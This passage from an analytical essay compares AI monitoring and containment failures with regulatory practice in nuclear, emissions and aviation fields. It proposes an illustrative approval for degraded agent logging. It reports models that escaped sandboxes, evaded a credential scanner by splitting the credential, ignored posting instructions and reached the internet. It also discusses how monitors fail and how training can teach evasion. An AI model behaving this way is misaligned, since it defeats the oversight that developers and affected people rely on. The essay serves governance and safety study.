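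The remaining substitute is precautionary classification, which means treating a model as above a danger threshold because nobody can show that it is below. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections against people stealing the model or using it to develop weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these safeguards, but it could no longer clearly rule this out.

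OpenAI followed the same reasoning in July 2025 when it treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. By contrast, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra did meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the system card that thezvi quotes.

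| Substitute | Main gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of evidence | One faulty test matters less | The tests may share a fault |
| Outside evaluators | Less control by the developer | Access, time and publication depend on the developer |
| Staged release | Evidence from real use | Misses rare events and exposes some people to the risk |
| Precautionary classification | Needs no exact measurement | Costly if the model is harmless, and inadequate if it is far above the threshold |

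Precautionary classification is the best choice when the developer has effective safeguards ready and a mistake could cause serious harm. The other three provide evidence that might later justify a lower classification. Staged release should not come first when the danger is severe, because it produces evidence only after people have started using the model.

### Assuming the worst about a model

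Precautionary classification resembles the emissions rule that substitutes pessimistic values for missing hours of data. But that rule relies on a known maximum for the chimney's emissions, and nobody knows the equivalent maximum for a model's capability.

The top of the error range isn't a usable substitute for a maximum. For Sol, leaving out the cheating produced a range that extended to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time human work, mostly because so little data remained. A regulator that used this figure would have to treat Sol as able to complete projects of that length, although the suite contained no task longer than 30 hours.

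When developers haven't measured a model's time horizon, they assign the model to a category that determines which safeguards to apply, but the category has no upper limit. Suppose a company designs its safeguards for models with horizons between 40 and 100 hours, and classifies an unmeasured model as "above 40". The safeguards may be adequate if the real horizon is 60 hours, but they are too weak if it is 400, even though the classification was cautious. The company therefore needs separate evidence that the model is not far above the threshold, such as a comparison with earlier models or a harder test that the model clearly fails.

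The incentives differ as well. A power station loses more allowances the longer an outage lasts, but a developer that has already adopted stricter safeguards may lose little if its test stays broken for another year. It might prefer not to repair a test that could put the model in a higher category. A regulator could give the developer a reason to repair the test by setting a deadline, as the simulator rule does, and requiring the next category's safeguards if the developer misses it.

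## Approving substitute measures for AI monitoring

Someone must have the authority to set such a deadline. As of December 2026, no government appears to have a procedure for approving a substitute when the monitoring of an AI system is degraded. The developer or the company using the system usually makes the decision.

### Who can decide

In the European Union, the Commission supervises general-purpose models, the kind that most AI agents run on. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand information from a provider, evaluate a model, require measures to reduce a risk and impose fines. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The introduction to the code's safety chapter recognises alternative means that achieve equal or better results more efficiently. A provider that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission that it has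 other adequate means of complying.

A provider could use either route to argue that a new monitor is as good as the one it replaces, much as a US reactor owner can propose an alternative under 10 CFR 50.55a(z). But the passage in the code covers better methods and doesn't address broken ones. It also contains no test of equivalence and no time limit.

In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the California law and the EU rules. It applies to OpenAI's released models and to some internal uses where a model might get around oversight.

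An AI developer can revise its own framework, somewhat as a reactor licensee can revise its fire programme. The licensee must preserve safe shutdown when it does so. California sets no comparable condition, but it requires the developer to publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The law may not require the monitoring at all. OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

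The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, so it does not require the companies to get permission before departing from a measure they promised.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) comes closer to a procedure. The three US agencies published these ten voluntary practices on 16 October for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices include validating monitors and verifying containment before an agent resumes work. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should have a shutdown policy for monitor outages and tampering. Before restarting an agent, they should check that the monitors, logging, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leaders should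 be satisfied with the risk.

A developer could use these practices to stop and restart an agent. They are much less helpful for keeping the agent running with a weaker monitor, which the reactor rules cover in detail.

Little of this applies to the company whose agent issues refunds, because it did not develop the model and its agent is probably not high-risk under EU law. Its own managers decide whether to approve a substitute measure, subject to the company's contracts and to general laws such as those on data protection.

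### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. In one task, it was told to post results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and then posted them to a public GitHub page as well. In another, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

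The scanner worked as designed, but its coverage was too narrow. It checked actions one at a time, so it could miss an unacceptable sequence whose steps each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence. This monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the model to retain its instructions for longer.

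OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI described the ones they missed as low in severity. It gave no figures for the share caught or the severity of those missed. The replays could also differ from the original sessions, so the safeguards would not necessarily have caught an action that didn't recur.

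One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no harm only because it timed out. A reviewer should grade a miss by what the action could have done, because the next command might not time out.

OpenAI restored limited access after concluding from its own tests that this was safe, and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It has since adjusted the monitor to interrupt users less often. Each adjustment could make the monitor miss more, so the earlier replay results don't automatically apply to the adjusted version.

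### OpenAI's September pause

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the next month that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run and use of a model with tools. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It used the two-week pause to harden its research environments and extend the monitoring.

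When the new monitor alerts staff to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, which gives the company a reason to keep the coverage narrow.

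In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The company resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This fault was mainly in containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* presents offline environments as part of the remedy.

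For evidence, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out. They found unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs before it resumed training. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company found no "trivially" easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. The test was demanding enough to find real weaknesses, but "trivially" doesn't rule out a harder route, and a search that found several unknown flaws in 11 days may have missed others.

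According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company believed that frontier training should be done without live internet access. It monitored all internal deployments that used tools and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

### Anthropic's paused tests and training

Anthropic's pause followed the three break-ins that it reported on 30 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside evaluator's environment had been open to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had relied largely on the environment's configuration to contain its models. It generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after evaluations, although it needed monitoring that would raise an alert while they were running.

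The company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its main substitute was a classifier designed to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. In the evaluations that used its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources, though models had used several misconfigurations. This result is evidence about the old containment, but it does not measure how often the new classifier misses an attempt.

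The conditions for resuming depended on the type of work. Internal evaluations restarted once the new measures were in place, and outside evaluations restarted under practices that include checking the sandbox before each one. Most of the paused training resumed, but some environments had to wait for a manual review or a newer version of the classifier. Airlines treat faulty flight simulators in much the same way.

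Manual review also makes mistakes. In earlier checks of training environments, Anthropic's staff dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in use. Anthropic later concluded that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution.

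### What an outsider could check

Outsiders can confirm parts of these accounts. The long-running model's GitHub post was public, and other programmers built on it. After OpenAI reported a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, the Brotli project published its own record of the flaw. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported an incident from its own tests of an Anthropic model.

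The evidence for the substitute measures is mostly private, including the replayed sessions, the severity grades and how often the new monitors miss something. Readers also can't confirm that a pause covered all the work the developer named, or that staff stop a run if they are still in doubt after 30 minutes.

Outside reviewers with access have found problems that the developers' own accounts would not have revealed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. An NRC inspector in that position would normally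 leave the item open. Anthropic has also planned to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents.

### Safety cases before training

In several industries, the operator sets out its whole argument in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 28 September, with its training still paused, OpenAI proposed applying the idea before deployment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

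The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main safeguards. Developers would store agents' transcripts so that nobody could alter them, monitor runs live and pause a run automatically after a serious alert. They would also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set the levels of recognition that would block a run. The guidelines do not cover deployment, so they would not apply to the refund agent.

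According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the case in their performance reviews. This would give them a reason to take safety seriously, but everyone with a veto would still work for the developer. A reactor licensee's managers can also stop work, but the NRC still carries out its own inspections.

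The rule on alerts also has a gap. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, but someone can acknowledge an alert without knowing what caused it. OpenAI's August rule is stricter because staff must show that the alert is false, and a developer could adopt both rules.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi judged that the proposal would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it, but he did not know whether it would be enough. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. That body could write the common tests that AI monitoring lacks, though it would be setting standards for its own founders.

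OpenAI's leaders have since gone further, proposing that a company prove its safeguards adequate before a model passes each agreed limit on capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The criteria for passing the first limit would focus on how well people can monitor the model, so a developer with degraded monitoring would have difficulty passing it. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

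The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published perplexity values for its models, but it calculated them with its own code, and outsiders can't verify them.

### An illustrative approval

The approval below is an illustration that no regulator has issued or endorsed. It covers the customer service agent whose log misses 2,000 of its 50,000 daily tool calls, and the company's head of risk signs it. It assumes that the log collector is overloaded, that the repair takes five days, and that the receiving systems hold records of 1,400 of the missing calls.

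| Line | Terms | Practice it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Function lost | The log misses about 2,000 tool calls a day, including the input, permission and result of each | NRC operability determinations, which start from the specified function |
| Substitute | Staff copy the receiving systems' records every hour. A person approves each irreversible action and records the decision outside the agent's log | NRC fire evaluations, which match the measure to the lost layer |
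| Evidence | Staff send 300 harmless calls to the receiving systems and find all 300 in their records. Approvers refuse all 20 improper requests that staff insert | EPA tests with gas of a known concentration |
| Remaining gap | About 600 calls a day appear in neither the log nor the receiving systems' records, or 3,000 over five days | NRC's notes on leak monitors, which state what a sample can't replace |
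| Operating limits | No change to the model, its instructions or its tools. No bulk export of customer data. The payment system rejects refunds beyond $20,000 a day in total | Conditions in an airline's minimum equipment list |
| Expiry | Five days after discovery. Someone who does not run the agent must approve any extension, counting every day since discovery | The FAA's limit on broken flight recorders, and the NRC's count from discovery |
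| Automatic stop | The gateway blocks the agent at expiry, if more than 5 percent of an hour's calls are missing, if an hourly copy is 30 minutes late, or if a reviewer records an unauthorised action | Brunswick's missed air sample, and the railroad waiver's return to normal inspections |
| Reporting duty | The head of risk gets a daily count of missing calls and immediate notice of any stop. Users can see the fault listed beside the agent. A written account follows within 60 days | NRC event reports, and the list of faults in a flight simulator |

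The results in the evidence line provide weaker assurance than they appear to. With 95 percent confidence, 300 successes out of 300 show that the receiving systems miss no more than about 1 percent of such calls. At the same confidence level, 20 correct refusals out of 20 mean that approvers could be letting through as many as 14 percent of improper requests. To show that this rate is below 5 percent, staff would have to insert about 60 improper requests and see all of them refused.

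A strict approver would not sign before knowing which tools the 600 calls used. If the calls were lookups of customer records, neither the refund limit nor the approval of irreversible actions would apply to them, and the company might have to disable the lookup tool until the monitoring system is repaired.

The reporting duty should cover any unauthorised action, whatever caused it. The October practices define a "control incident" more narrowly, as significant actions that nobody instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that under this definition an action counts as instructed even if an attacker planted the instruction. If a customer got a refund by hiding a command in an email, the refund would therefore not count as a control incident, although the company would want to know about it.

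### How far the comparison holds

Most lines of this approval needed little change to apply to AI monitoring. An approver can state an AI monitor's purpose, count the days since it failed and name the event that ends the permission, just as they can for a smoke detector. Developers under pressure have also arrived at similar practices, such as Anthropic's separate conditions for each kind of work. Other parts of the comparison between AI monitors and conventional safety systems are weaker.

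A company using AI usually has no licence to amend, but it could write the approval into its contract with a customer, who could then enforce the expiry date. Reactor licensees approve some substitute measures without asking the regulator first, but inspectors can check those decisions later. Nobody checks the refund company's decisions unless it hires an auditor or a customer insists on one.

Accident frequencies are unknown too, so the company can't divide a risk limit by a rise in risk to calculate an allowed number of days. It can limit the possible loss instead. If all 2,000 unseen calls a day were refunds of $100, the company would lose $200,000 a day. The payment system's limit caps that loss at $20,000 a day, however often the agent goes wrong. No such limit exists for confidential information, because a single disclosure can do most of the harm and nobody can reverse it.

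A developer can update a model overnight and void the evidence for a substitute measure, whereas Oconee's coolant became cleaner over years before anyone noticed the effect on the leak alarm. Freezing the model for five days prevents this but may delay the fix for a known flaw. A better rule would allow an update once staff had repeated the tests in the evidence line. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and required every repaired environment to pass certification again.

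The hardest objection is that the agent may respond to the change in monitoring. OpenAI's model worked around the scanner that had blocked it, whereas a fire burns the same way whether a detector or a patrol is used to spot it. Training can make this worse because a model that earns more reward when a monitor misses something may learn to evade the monitor. To avoid encouraging evasion, Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training. For a similar reason, OpenAI's guidelines would hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model. The October practices recommend that both people and AI systems attack a monitor before anyone relies on it.

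Regulators have experience with people who exploit gaps in monitoring. The EPA guards against a power station that switches off its monitor while its pollution controls are down, and the railroad waiver forbids lowering a speed limit just before a test. These rules are a better model for AI agents than the fire watch because regulators wrote them expecting someone to look for the gap. But they work partly because companies fear penalties, and nobody can fine an AI model. The refund company therefore has to put the stop and the refund limit in systems whose settings the agent cannot change, and have someone try to get past them before signing the approval.
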